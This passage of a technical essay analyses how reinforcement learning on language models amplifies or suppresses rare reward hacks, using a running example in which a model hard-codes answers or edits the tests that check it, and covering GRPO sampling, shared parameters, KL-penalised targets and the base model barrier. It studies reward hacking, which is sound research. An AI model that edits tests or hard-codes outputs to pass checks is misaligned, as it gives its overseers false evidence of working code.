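The right-hand side is the same for all three successful behaviours, so the difference 1/z_i − 1/z_j stays constant throughout training. If we scale the starting values so that each z_i equals the initial probability, 1/z is 5 for honest solutions and 100 for hard-coding, a difference of 95. The honest z can grow without limit, but 1/z for hard-coding stays above 95. The hard-coding z therefore starts at 0.01 and can never exceed 1/95, or about 0.0105.

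The four logit speeds also sum to zero, so the product of the z values stays constant. Together, these facts determine the whole mixture at any given average reward.

| | At the start | When hard-coding peaks | When average reward reaches 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.21 | 0.525 | 0.99 |
| Honest solutions | 20% | 51.2% | 98.7% |
| Hard-coding | 1% | 1.29% | 0.27% |
| Test-editing, per million rollouts | 1 | 1.26 | 0.26 |
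| Failures | 79% | 47.5% | 1% |

The hack rate rises at first because every successful response, including hard-coding, gains probability as failures become less likely. It falls once hard-coding loses probability to honest solutions faster than it gains probability from failures. The model hacks more often than the base model when the average reward is 0.5, but only about a quarter as often as the base model by the time it reaches 0.99.

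If we swap the two starting probabilities, so that hard-coding begins at 20% and honest solutions at 1%, the outcome also swaps, with hard-coding ending at 98.7% and honest solutions at 0.27%. The rewards and the network are the same in both cases.

If we draw the four logits independently from one distribution, then by symmetry a policy that nearly always solves the problem also has the same volume as one that nearly always hard-codes or nearly always edits the test. A volume argument would therefore imply that the three outcomes are equally likely. But training makes one of them hundreds of times more common than the next, and the starting probabilities alone determine which one. Real networks may well give these policies different volumes, but the equation has no term that depends on volume.

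Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove the corresponding result for GRPO. They find that the log ratio of two correct responses' probabilities changes, on average, in proportion to the difference between those probabilities. The response that starts out more probable therefore tends to become even more probable relative to the other. They also prove that once the model has stopped making errors, every mixture of correct responses is equally optimal, so the reward doesn't determine which mixture the model learns.

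With unlimited samples, GRPO's division by the standard deviation doesn't change the mixtures in the table. It multiplies all four speeds by the same factor, so it only changes how soon the average reward reaches 0.99.

Unequal rewards can change the final outcome, though sometimes only after a long delay. Mei and colleagues studied three responses with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, and compared two starting points that both gave the worst response a probability of 0.94. When the best response began at 0.05 and the second-best at 0.01, training came close to the best policy within about 100 steps. When those two probabilities were swapped, training first moved toward the second-best response and took more than 7,000 steps to escape.

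Mei and Osband (2026) explain the delay in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. While bad responses keep the average reward low, the second-best response scores above average, so training reinforces it, and its logit rises quickly because it is common. The best response has a larger advantage but a tiny probability, so its logit hardly moves. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) describes the same two stages in a toy simulation, where a likely but inferior response first gains probability and can later lose it to a better one. An honest solution that earns slightly more reward than a hack could therefore remain less likely than the hack for most of a training run of ordinary length, even if it would eventually overtake it.

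### What small groups of rollouts miss

Both calculations so far use exact gradients. A real run has only the rollouts it samples, and the chance that N independent rollouts include at least one response of probability p is

1 − (1 − p)^N

In the running example, a group of 16 rollouts has about a 15% chance of including hard-coding and a 0.0016% chance of including test-editing. A 50% chance of seeing test-editing at least once would require about 693,000 rollouts.

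Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, analyse what happens when a group misses a rare correct response but still produces an update. Let μ be the probability that a rollout succeeds, and τ the probability that it succeeds in a particular rare way. The chance that a group of N has mixed rewards but contains none of these rare successes is

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N

"Correct" here means only that the response earns the reward, so the formula also covers a rare hack. For hard-coding in the running example, μ is 0.21 and τ is 0.01. The chance that a group produces an update but leaves out the rare response is 32% for groups of two, rises to a peak of 83% at 14, and falls to 8% at 256. It is lower for very small groups because their rewards are often equal, which produces no update, and for very large groups because they usually include the rare response.

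In one such GRPO update, a group of eight contains two honest solutions and six failures. At a learning rate of 1 (much larger than in practice), the honest logit rises by 0.43 and the failure logit falls by the same amount. The hard-coding logit doesn't change, because the advantages in the group add up to zero. The probability of hard-coding still rises a little, from 1% to 1.2%, because failures have become less common. But honest solutions go from 20 times as common as hard-coding to 31 times as common. When this happens repeatedly, hard-coding becomes ever rarer relative to honest solutions, and eventually its probability falls.

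Plyusov and colleagues simulated this process with 128,000 possible responses, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of correct responses grew at every group size, but at intermediate sizes most of the correct responses that the model started with lost probability to a smaller set.

Plyusov and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, a language model from Alibaba, on mathematics. With groups of 2, 8 and 32, the model's average score on a single attempt was 36.2%, 37.3% and 39.2%. The share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts was 75.0%, 64.1% and 70.1%. Compared with groups of two, groups of eight slightly improved the typical answer but lost many of the rarer ways of reaching a solution. They call the match with their theory qualitative because the formula can't predict exactly which group sizes will do worst in a real model.

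Their remedy, F-GRPO, reduces the weight of prompts on which most rollouts already succeed. With groups of eight, it raised the 256-attempt score from 64.1% to 70.3% and the single-attempt score from 37.3% to 38.6%. This is an improvement for mathematics, but in an environment with loopholes the method could also protect rare hacks if the scoring program can't distinguish them from rare proofs. The experiments measured benchmark scores rather than hack rates, so they don't show whether this happens.

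Sampling alone can also determine which response a policy comes to favor. If two successful responses start with equal probabilities, the exact gradient keeps them equal. But when Lochab and colleagues trained a small simulated policy from a uniform distribution, GRPO amplified whichever correct response happened to be more common in the early batches until the policy concentrated on it. Different runs from the same starting point can therefore end up favoring different responses.

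Huang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward*, observed a related loss in large language models. GRPO training gradually eliminated low-probability uses of words such as "wait" and "perhaps", which often begin a new line of reasoning. They attribute this to excessive penalties on those words when they appear in failed responses. A rare behaviour can therefore disappear because it appeared in failed responses during training, as well as because it never appeared at all.

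A whole training run contains many more rollouts than a single group. The language-model experiments in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* used 256 prompts per batch, 16 rollouts per prompt and 1,000 steps, or about 4.1 million rollouts. A hack with a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout would have a 98% chance of appearing at least once in such a run. In a model with a separate logit for every response to every prompt, one appearance would hardly matter, because it would make the hack more likely only on that prompt.

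### Shared parameters

Language models don't have separate logits for each response. The same parameters produce every response to every prompt, and this is the most important thing the calculations leave out. Suppose an update reinforces a response y with advantage A. For a small learning rate η, the log-probability of another response y′, possibly to a different prompt, changes by about

η A ∇ log π_θ(y) · ∇ log π_θ(y′)

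The dot product measures how similarly the two responses depend on the parameters. If it is positive, reinforcing one response makes the other more likely. A single successful test edit could make test-editing more common on thousands of other prompts, including some where the model has never tried it. Training on honest solutions could also make a hack more likely if the solutions share many steps with it, such as opening the test file to see what it checks.

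The vanishing-gradient result of Razin and colleagues holds only partly after this change. They prove that for any network, the gradient from a single prompt is small when the rewards for that prompt barely vary, but gradients from other prompts can still change its responses. Theorems about which response the policy ends up favouring depend more on the logits being independent. Mei and Osband proved that a modified policy gradient, which Osband had introduced in earlier work, always reaches the best policy when the logits are independent. They then constructed an exact counterexample with shared parameters in which it can get stuck at a worse one. In a test on handwritten digits with a small shared network, the modified method still recovered from bad starting points faster than the ordinary policy gradient.

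A maze experiment by Plyusov and colleagues suggests that interactions between prompts matter in practice. Each maze had only one path that earned the reward, so different successful responses to the same maze couldn't compete with each other. The chance of finding the path within many attempts still fell during training. Interference between mazes through shared parameters could explain this, although the experiment didn't isolate the cause.

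Even the running example assumes sharing, because it gives all honest solutions one logit, so that reinforcing any of them reinforces the rest equally. Suppose instead that the 20% consists of 1,000 different texts with separate logits, each with a probability of 0.0002, while hard-coding is a single text with a probability of 0.01. Hard-coding is now 50 times as likely as any individual honest text, so its logit rises 50 times as fast. By the time the average reward reaches 0.99, the hack rate has risen from 1% to about 6.4%, whereas in the original calculation it fell to 0.27%. Lochab and colleagues make the same assumption as the running example when they treat all solutions that use one reasoning strategy as a single response. A real model will be somewhere between the two extremes, depending on how much reinforcing one text also reinforces others through shared parameters.

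## Extending the posterior to reinforcement learning

The posterior in the MNIST experiments needs a fixed dataset, but one could try to define another posterior for data that the policy generates. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest attempt so far. It extends singular learning theory to reinforcement learning. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of Bayesian statistics for models, such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings produce the same behaviour. The theory describes how a posterior moves between regions of parameter space as the amount of data grows.

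### Scoring a policy on another policy's rollouts

In their setup, each data point is a pair (θ_i, y_i), where y_i is a rollout and θ_i is the parameter setting of the behaviour policy, the policy that produced it. The θ_i can all be equal or change from batch to batch, as they do in training. The data still depend on the parameters, but the dataset now records which parameters produced each rollout, so a calculation can correct for this dependence.

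Elliott and colleagues score policies by regret, G(θ), the best achievable average reward minus the average reward of the policy with parameters θ. Each rollout y has a shortfall, g(y), the best expected reward from its starting point minus the reward it earned. In the prime-counting example, g is 0 for every rewarded response, including the hacks, and 1 for every failure.

Averaging g over the rollouts estimates the regret of the policies that generated them. To estimate the regret of some other policy θ from the same rollouts, Elliott and colleagues use importance weighting:

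G_n(θ) = (1/n) Σ [π_θ(y_i) / π_θi(y_i)] g(y_i)

Suppose the base model produces 1,000 rollouts, of which 790 fail, and a candidate policy is half as likely to produce each of those failures. Each failure then gets a weight of 0.5, so the candidate's estimated regret is 0.395. We can calculate this without running the candidate. If a rollout is a sequence of actions, we divide the candidate's probability of each action by the base model's and multiply these ratios to get the rollout's weight. The environment's probabilities cancel, so the calculation needs only the two policies' action probabilities.

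The method requires the behaviour policy to give nonzero probability to every rollout the scored policy can produce (a support condition). If the behaviour policy gives a rollout zero probability, its reward cannot be learned from any amount of data.

The last step turns scores into a distribution over parameters. Elliott and colleagues follow a convention from control theory in which probability is proportional to e^(−cost). Starting from a prior φ(θ), they define

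p(θ | data) = φ(θ) exp(−n G_n(θ)) / Z

where Z makes the total probability 1. This is a Gibbs posterior, which uses a loss where ordinary Bayesian statistics would use the probability of the data. At n = 1,000, a policy whose estimated regret is 0.01 higher than another's loses a factor of e^10, or about 22,000. On paper, this repairs the premise that every function has a score on the data, whether or not training has ever produced it.

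### Free energy and the local learning coefficient

The posterior probability of a region of parameter space depends on how good its policies are and how much volume they occupy. Elliott and colleagues measure the combination by the region's free energy, which is minus the logarithm of φ(θ) exp(−n G_n(θ)) summed over the region. Lower free energy means higher posterior probability. Under their assumptions, the free energy near a solution with regret G is approximately

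F = nG + λ log n

where λ is the local learning coefficient. It describes how quickly the volume of nearly equivalent parameters shrinks as the standard gets stricter. Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose regret is within ε of the solution's own. As ε falls, their volume falls roughly as ε^λ. If there is one parameter and regret rises as its square, the acceptable range has a width proportional to √ε, so λ is 1/2. If regret rises as the fourth power, the range is wider and λ is 1/4. A parameter with no effect on behaviour adds nothing to λ.

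This also explains the second term in the formula. With n rollouts, the factor exp(−n G_n(θ)) removes most of the weight from parameter settings whose regret is more than about 1/n above the solution's. The remaining volume is proportional to n^(−λ), so its negative logarithm contributes λ log n. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) similarly splits the posterior for supervised learning into the depth and breadth of a minimum.

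Suppose a simple policy works on 99% of prompts and a complex one works on all of them, so their regrets differ by 0.01, and suppose the complex policy's λ is higher by 50. At n = 10,000, the simple policy's regret term is larger by 100, but its complexity term is smaller by 50 × ln 10,000, or about 461, so it has overwhelmingly more posterior weight. The two policies have equal weight when n / ln n = 50 / 0.01 = 5,000, at n of about 54,500. The switch is abrupt. After another 1,000 rollouts, the complex policy has nearly 9,000 times the weight of the simple one.

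The more important case for reward hacking is when both policies earn the same reward. The regret terms then cancel, and the simpler policy's advantage keeps growing with n. If a policy that always edits the test had a λ 2 lower than one that always solves the problem, the posterior would favour test-editing by about 10^8 to 1 at n = 10,000.

This formula has no term for how often the base model edits tests. That frequency could enter through φ, with a prior concentrated around the base model's weights, but the prior adds only a constant to the free energy, which the log n term eventually outgrows. In the four-logit calculation, by contrast, the starting probabilities alone determined which rewarded behaviour won. So even the repaired posterior can predict a different outcome from the one training produces, and only experiments can show how often that happens.

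### The gridworld experiment

Elliott and colleagues tested the theory on a game in which a mouse looked for cheese on a 13×13 grid, with walls around the edge and 121 open cells inside. The mouse moved one cell at a time and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the cheese. In the main experiment, each extra step reduced that reward by 2%. The cheese was in the top-left corner in 40% of episodes and equally likely to be in any open cell in the rest. The policy was a small image-processing network, trained with plain REINFORCE on batches from 9,600 parallel copies of the game.

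The theory predicts that training moves in jumps from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. To measure complexity, Elliott and colleagues took a partly trained network and moved its parameters at random while pulling them towards low regret and back towards their starting values. The estimate of λ is the average rise in regret along the way, multiplied by 1,000 in this experiment. The estimate is small if moving in most directions barely raises regret. They did this for 25 runs with different random seeds, at six points in each phase of training.

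| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean estimate of λ | Standard deviation across estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28.4 | 5.7 |
| 2 | Heads for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it can do so without a detour | 126.2 | 47.0 |
| 3 | Takes a shortest path to the cheese | 328.7 | 85.2 |

Regret fell sharply at each transition and the estimate of λ rose sharply, as predicted. Across the 23 runs that went through all three phases, the relationship between the two was clearly nonlinear (p = 0.0001), so the estimate isn't just regret in another form. The overall size of the weights grew steadily throughout.

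A mouse whose training stopped in phase 2 would run to the corner even when the cheese was somewhere else. Elliott and colleagues use this as an example of learning a simple policy instead of the intended one, and suggest that reward hacking could work similarly. A network trained to predict human preferences might learn that people like longer answers, because length is simpler to represent than quality. Reinforcement learning would then exploit this mistake by making answers longer.

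The experiment supports the theory's general picture, but other theories can also explain much of the result. Plateaus followed by sudden improvement also occur in ordinary softmax policy gradients, as in the three-response example of Mei and colleagues. A policy that responds to the cheese's position will probably need more precisely set parameters than one that ignores it, however training finds the policy. The estimates also cover a fairly wide neighbourhood. In phase 3, the wandering networks lost about 0.33 of reward on average, while λ is defined in the limit as ε goes to zero.

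The timing fits much less well. Elliott and colleagues suggest matching n to the number of rollouts seen in training. A rough calculation from the rules of the game gives a difference in regret of about 0.1 between the first two phases. Their λ values differ by about 98, so the posterior should switch before n reaches 10,000, which is roughly one batch. But the fit by Elliott and colleagues to the training runs puts the transition at around 990 batches, or about 9.5 million rollouts. Constant terms and errors in λ could account for part of this, but a thousandfold gap suggests that n can't simply be the number of rollouts.

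The fitted transition from phase 1 to phase 2 comes later as random placement of the cheese becomes more common. This is also surprising, because Elliott and colleagues reason that more random placement gives the mouse more incentive to leave phase 1.

### Assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem assumes that no possible rollout earns more than the best expected reward from its starting point. This is true in the gridworld and for a coding task with a fixed checker, provided the network can represent an optimal policy. A softmax policy doesn't strictly meet that condition, because an optimal policy gives every failure a probability of zero and softmax can only get close to zero. The assumption fails in games of chance, where a lucky rollout can earn more than the best possible average.

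The proof also assumes that the behaviour policies converge to a fixed, suboptimal policy. This assumption fits poorly with successful training, in which the policies generating the data approach the optimum.

Elliott and colleagues call the relationship between their posterior and SGD an open problem. Even if the theorem holds exactly, it describes an idealised learner that reweights all of parameter space at once, whereas SGD follows one path through it. For supervised learning, Smith and Le proposed that the noise from small batches pushes SGD towards broad minima, with a strength of about ηN/B, where η is the learning rate, N the size of the training set and B the batch size. A policy gradient method that samples fresh rollouts has no fixed N, and its noise depends on what the current policy does. With GRPO, a prompt whose rollouts all earn the same reward adds no noise, however broad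 or narrow the surrounding region.

The paper studies no language model and no extremely rare rewarded action. An untrained mouse chooses each of its four moves about a quarter of the time and often starts near the cheese. The experiment therefore doesn't test the theory on a rare loophole, which would be its hardest case.

### Why rare responses break the estimate

A softmax policy gives every response nonzero probability, so it always meets the support condition formally. Importance weighting then gives the right answer on average over many repetitions of the experiment, but the answer from a single run can be very wrong.

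The base model edits the test once in a million responses (p = 10⁻⁶). If we use its rollouts to score the candidate policy that always edits the test, each test-editing rollout gets a weight of 1,000,000 and every other rollout gets a weight of 0. With 1,000 rollouts, there is a 99.9% chance that none of them edits the test, in which case the candidate's estimated reward is 0. If one does, the estimate is 1,000, although no policy can earn more than 1. The variance of a single weighted reward is 1/p − 1, or 999,999, so it would take about 100 million rollouts to reduce the standard error to 0.1.

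Variance sometimes exaggerates the number of samples required. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that in many settings the number is about e^KL, where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the scored distribution from the one that generated the samples. This divergence is the average log importance weight under the scored distribution. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes that KL can be finite even when the variance is infinite, because taking logarithms reduces the influence of rare, enormous weights. For the test-editing policy, KL is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, so the threshold is about a million rollouts, the number in which the base model is expected to edit the test once.

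The problem may not show up in the data. When none of the 1,000 rollouts edits the test, every weighted reward is 0, so the sample variance is also 0 and the estimate looks perfectly precise. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove more generally that, for any tolerance, the sample variance will probably fall below it by a sample size that doesn't depend on the two distributions, even when an accurate estimate would need far more data.

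In long rollouts, ordinary actions can produce huge weights. If the behaviour policy makes each of 20 choices by a coin flip and the candidate always makes the same 20 choices, the one matching sequence has a weight of 2^20, or about a million. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) describes one remedy, capping the weights, which makes the estimate more stable but biases it against rare responses. With a cap of 100, the average estimated reward of the test-editing policy would be 0.0001 instead of 1. Importance weighting works much better when researchers can sample from a distribution chosen to produce the rare response often, as in some methods for estimating low hack rates.

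The error goes the other way in the Gibbs posterior, because the formula weights shortfalls rather than rewards. The test-editing policy never fails, so every failure in the data gets a weight of 0 and the policy's estimated regret is 0, which happens to be correct. But suppose another policy always gives one particular wrong answer, which the base model gives once in a million responses. Until that answer appears in the data, this policy's estimated regret is also 0, although its true regret is 1. A policy that always solves the problem has the same estimated regret, so the posterior will give more probability to whichever of the two has more volume. In policy-gradient training, no rollout reinforces the wrong answer, so nothing comparable pushes the policy towards it.

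With enough data, the posterior corrects this mistake. The theorem covers the large-data limit, and its proof requires only that the importance weights have a finite maximum M near the optimal policies. In the running example, M would have to be at least a million if the test-editing policy counts as optimal. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough for a given M, so it can't guarantee that the formula describes a run of ordinary length.

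The experiment doesn't settle this either, because it hardly uses importance weighting. Elliott and colleagues trained with REINFORCE on fresh rollouts from the current policy. They also drew fresh rollouts at each step to estimate λ, since this usually has lower variance.

### A posterior over responses

Researchers also describe reinforcement learning on language models as Bayesian in a second sense, which has nothing to do with parameter volume. Many training recipes subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model π₀, and maximise

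average reward − β KL(π ‖ π₀)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the best possible policy under this objective is

π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

We can see why by solving this equation for r(y) and substituting the result into the objective, which gives β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*, where the divergence is zero. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for whole sequences of actions, so the result also covers models that work as agents. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

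Korbak and colleagues interpret π₀ as a prior, exp(r(y)/β) as evidence and π* as the posterior. This posterior is a distribution over responses, and so a single policy, whereas the Gibbs posterior is a distribution over parameters, and each draw from it is a complete policy. Two networks with different architectures but identical base policies have the same π*, even if test-editing policies fill much of one network's parameter space and almost none of the other's.

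The target depends on the form of the penalty as well as its strength. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that reversing the direction of the KL divergence changes the family of target distributions. Without a penalty, the objective has no unique target when several responses earn full reward. Some developers stop training once KL reaches a chosen limit instead of adding an explicit penalty. Korbak and colleagues' argument doesn't cover that case, although *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) suggests that the difference may not matter much in practice.

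Small changes in β can greatly change the probability of a hack. Suppose a hack has a probability of 10^-6 under the base model and is the only response that earns a reward of 1, while all others earn 0. At β = 0.1, the target multiplies the hack's weight by e^10, or about 22,000, which gives it a probability of 2.2%. At β = 0.05, the factor is e^20, and the probability is 99.8%. The probability is 50% at a β of about 0.072.

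The prime-counting example has three rewarded behaviours, and the target multiplies all of them by the same factor. Honest solutions therefore stay exactly 20 times as common as hard-coding.

| | Base model | Target at β = 0.1 | Exact policy gradient without a penalty, at average reward 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest solutions | 20% | 95.2% | 98.7% |
| Hard-coding | 1% | 4.8% | 0.27% |
| Test-editing, per million rollouts | 1 | 4.8 | 0.26 |
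| Failures | 79% | 0.02% | 1% |

The target's hack rate is nearly 18 times that of the unpenalised policy gradient, which made hard-coding rarer relative to honest solutions during training. A run with the penalty would restore the 20-to-1 ratio if it followed the exact gradient for long enough, but if a developer stopped it early, its hack rate could be quite different from the target's.

### The target and what training reaches

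Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it, and note that either can go wrong independently. They also list results that their account doesn't yet explain, such as one set of experiments in which average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the base model throughout training.

For a rare hack, the approximation can fail very badly. Return to the case where only the hack earns a reward, and give it a logit θ that starts at θ₀. With the penalty, the exact gradient moves the logit at a speed of

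p(1 − p) [1 − β(θ − θ₀)]

The bracket reaches zero at the target, where θ has risen by 1/β. At the start, though, the bracket equals 1 and the speed is about 10^-6, the same as without a penalty. At β = 0.05, the target assigns the hack a probability of 99.8% from the outset, but the hack still takes a time of about 1.06 million to reach a probability of 1/2, slightly longer than the 1.00 million it takes with no penalty.

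A real run also has to sample the hack. At the base model's rate of one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 100,000 rollouts is about 10%. In the other 90% of runs, every rollout earns 0, just as it would if the hack earned nothing. If the hack did earn nothing, the target would be the base model itself. That is very different from the target when the hack is rewarded, but these runs have no data that would favour one over the other.

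One can draw from the target without training by sampling from the base model and rejecting most of the low-reward responses. However, the hack still has to appear among the samples first, so at β = 0.05 it would take about a million attempts to get one accepted response.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies what this gap means for people trying to fix a flawed reward. For simplicity, the paper assumes that training reaches the target exactly. In its model, an AI judge overrates a small set of bad outputs, and experts correct it by labelling examples before training begins. Each label corrects the judge's score for only one output.

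Suppose 100 bad outputs have a combined probability of 0.1% under the base model. According to their theorem, even 71,000 labels on base-model samples would, with 95% probability, leave at least about a dozen of these outputs uncorrected. Strong optimisation against the judge would then concentrate on those. Their alternative, envelope sampling, draws examples from a distribution that covers the models training might produce. With this method, about 1,500 labels would correct all 100 with 95% probability. In experiments on clinical notes and on a controlled test of sycophancy, corrections based on envelope samples reduced reward hacking where corrections based on base-model samples did not.

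However, envelope sampling has to produce the rare outputs to find them. In the clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues first trained a model against the uncorrected judge and then selected from its outputs. The method therefore relies on that first run getting close enough to its target for the bad outputs to appear.

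## Which solutions a model can reach by sampling

Most research on which outputs a training run can reach concerns correct answers rather than bad ones. Researchers want to know whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more reliable on problems it could already solve. The answer depends heavily on what counts as already being able to solve a problem.

### What a model could produce

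A model's exact support is the set of all responses it gives a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that for a softmax model this includes every finite text the generation rules allow. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a model that picks tokens uniformly at random would write any particular 100-token proof with probability 10^-500. The proof is in the model's exact support, but in practice sampling will never produce it.

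Empirical support is the set of responses likely enough to appear within a stated number of samples. In the prime-counting example, the base model edits the test once in a million responses, so the chance of seeing at least one edit is 0.8% in 8,192 samples and more than 99.99% in ten million. Someone who says that the base model "could already produce" a test edit is therefore right about exact support, but whether they are right about empirical support depends on the number of samples.

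Sampling settings also affect which solutions a model can reach. Wu and colleagues sample at a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens likelier, and with a top-p of 0.95, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. Suppose a hack must begin with a token of probability 0.001, and one other token has all the remaining probability. At a temperature of 0.6, the hack token's probability falls to about 0.00001, and the top-p rule then removes it. A training run that samples at a temperature of 1 without discarding any tokens would still produce it once in a thousand attempts on average.

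Reach refers to the problems that the trained model can solve but the base model failed to solve in a stated number of attempts.

### Gains and losses, question by question

The usual measure is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their trained versions on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as k grew. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128.

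The base models might have reached their correct answers by guessing. Yue and colleagues checked this by reading the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that the models had solved. In the school mathematics set GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but doesn't add new ones. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's answers, does add new solutions.

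An overall pass@k score can hide changes in which problems a model solves. Wu and colleagues therefore sorted questions by whether the base model and the trained model each solved them at least once. They classed questions that both models solved as preservation, those that only the trained model solved as expansion, those that only the base model solved as shrinkage, and those that neither solved as out of support. The models had 4,096 or 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and 1,024 or 2,048 at most others.

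| Trained model | Preserved | Gained | Lost | Neither solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

All six models lost more questions than they gained. Some questions would move in each direction by chance, since a model that solves a question once in 8,192 attempts can easily fail to solve it in the next 8,192. But if training had left the success probabilities unchanged, gains and losses should be about equal, whereas there were 48 gains and 175 losses.

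Most of the improvement came on questions in the preserved group. On a set of hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL solved 96% with one attempt per puzzle and the base model solved 12%, but both solved all of them within 2,048 attempts. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, ProRL solved 28% with one attempt and the base model solved 4%, but after 1,024 attempts ProRL had solved 30% and the base model 40%.

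The KL-penalised target scales up the probability of every correct response by the same factor, and Wu and colleagues prove that this can never lower the expected pass@k. Since the target wouldn't produce these losses, real training must depart from it, perhaps by favouring responses that were already common, as in the results of Lochab and colleagues.

Which solutions a model can reach depends on the training method as well as the data. Wu and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics dataset, once by supervised fine-tuning and once by a reinforcement learning method called DAPO. On the Minerva benchmark, DAPO did better with one attempt per problem (40.8% to 36.0%), but supervised fine-tuning did better with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%). Before either kind of training, the model scored 63.2% with 256 attempts, so supervised fine-tuning widened its empirical support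 and DAPO narrowed it.

### The base model barrier

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu give a theoretical reason for these limits. Their model writes a response of N tokens, one at a time, from a vocabulary of k tokens. The probability of the next token y is proportional to

exp(w · φ(x, earlier tokens, y))

where x is the prompt, φ is a fixed list of features and w is the list of parameters being trained. This is roughly like training only the last layer of a language model and freezing everything below it. Each prompt has exactly one correct response, and the reward is 1 for that response and 0 for all others.

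They also assume that some unit vector w* scores the correct next token higher than any other by a margin of at least γ whenever all the earlier tokens are correct. The feature vectors have norm at most 1.

Suppose the base model gives the correct response a probability of at least α. The theorem says that a variant of policy gradient can raise this to an average of 1 − ε using about

(1/α + 1/ε) / γ²

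reward queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. A reward query is one check of one response. With ε = 0.01, the number is about 200/γ² for α = 0.01 and about 1,000,100/γ² for α = 0.000001. This agrees with the 1/p₀ time for a rare loophole under the exact policy gradient, although here the parameters are shared between prompts.

If the base model does no better on a prompt than picking tokens at random, α is k^−N, where k is the number of possible tokens and N is the length of the response. With k = 10 and N = 20, 1/α is 10^20. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu call this the base model barrier. To bring the average error below ε, training has to deal with all but a fraction ε of prompts, so the number of queries needed depends on the ε-quantile of α across prompts. If the base model gives the correct response a probability below 10^-12 on 5% of prompts, getting the error much below 5% may take at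 least 10^12 queries. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method with only the base model and a reward for the final response can do much better.

Rewards for intermediate steps remove the barrier. If a checker can confirm each token as the model writes it, the model can find the correct first token by trial and error, then the second, and so on. The number of attempts then grows with N × k instead of k^N, or 200 instead of 10^20 in the example. In a simulation with 128-token responses, four of the 32 clusters of prompts started with a probability below 10^-12. Outcome rewards didn't improve any of the four, while token-by-token rewards raised their average.

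The theorem also keeps γ and α separate, whereas a volume argument would conflate them. By the margin condition, every w less than γ/2 away from w* still ranks the correct tokens first, so a larger margin means more of parameter space solves the task. Supervised training in the same setting needs about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, a bound that doesn't contain α, while training with outcome rewards depends on both γ and α. A solution can therefore have a large volume and be easy to learn from examples, yet be practically impossible to find by sampling.

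Real language models are less restricted than this one. Training changes their features as well as the final layer, most tasks have many correct responses, and practice on easy prompts may help with hard ones.

### Finishing, reliability and reach

Single-attempt scores can't show whether released models get past the barrier. A model might score higher because it stops before running out of tokens, because it makes fewer mistakes, or because it can solve new problems. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) separated these causes for 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each of which started from a base model that already wrote long chains of reasoning.

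Finishing is the part of the gain that comes from completing more answers within the token limit. If a base model finishes 60% of its answers and gets 70% of those right, it scores 42%. A trained model that finishes 90% and still gets 70% of those right scores 63%, and the whole 21-point gain comes from finishing more answers. Reliability is the part of the gain that comes from getting a larger share of the finished answers right.

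Yang measures net reach with eight attempts per problem. A model counts as failing a problem if it finishes all eight attempts and gets every one wrong. Yang adds up the trained model's success rates on the base model's failures, subtracts the sum of the base model's success rates on the trained model's failures, and divides the difference by the total number of problems. For example, in a set of 100 problems, the trained model might solve three of the base model's failures half the time, and the base model might solve two of the trained model's failures a quarter of the time. Net reach would then be (1.5 − 0.5)/100, or one percentage point.

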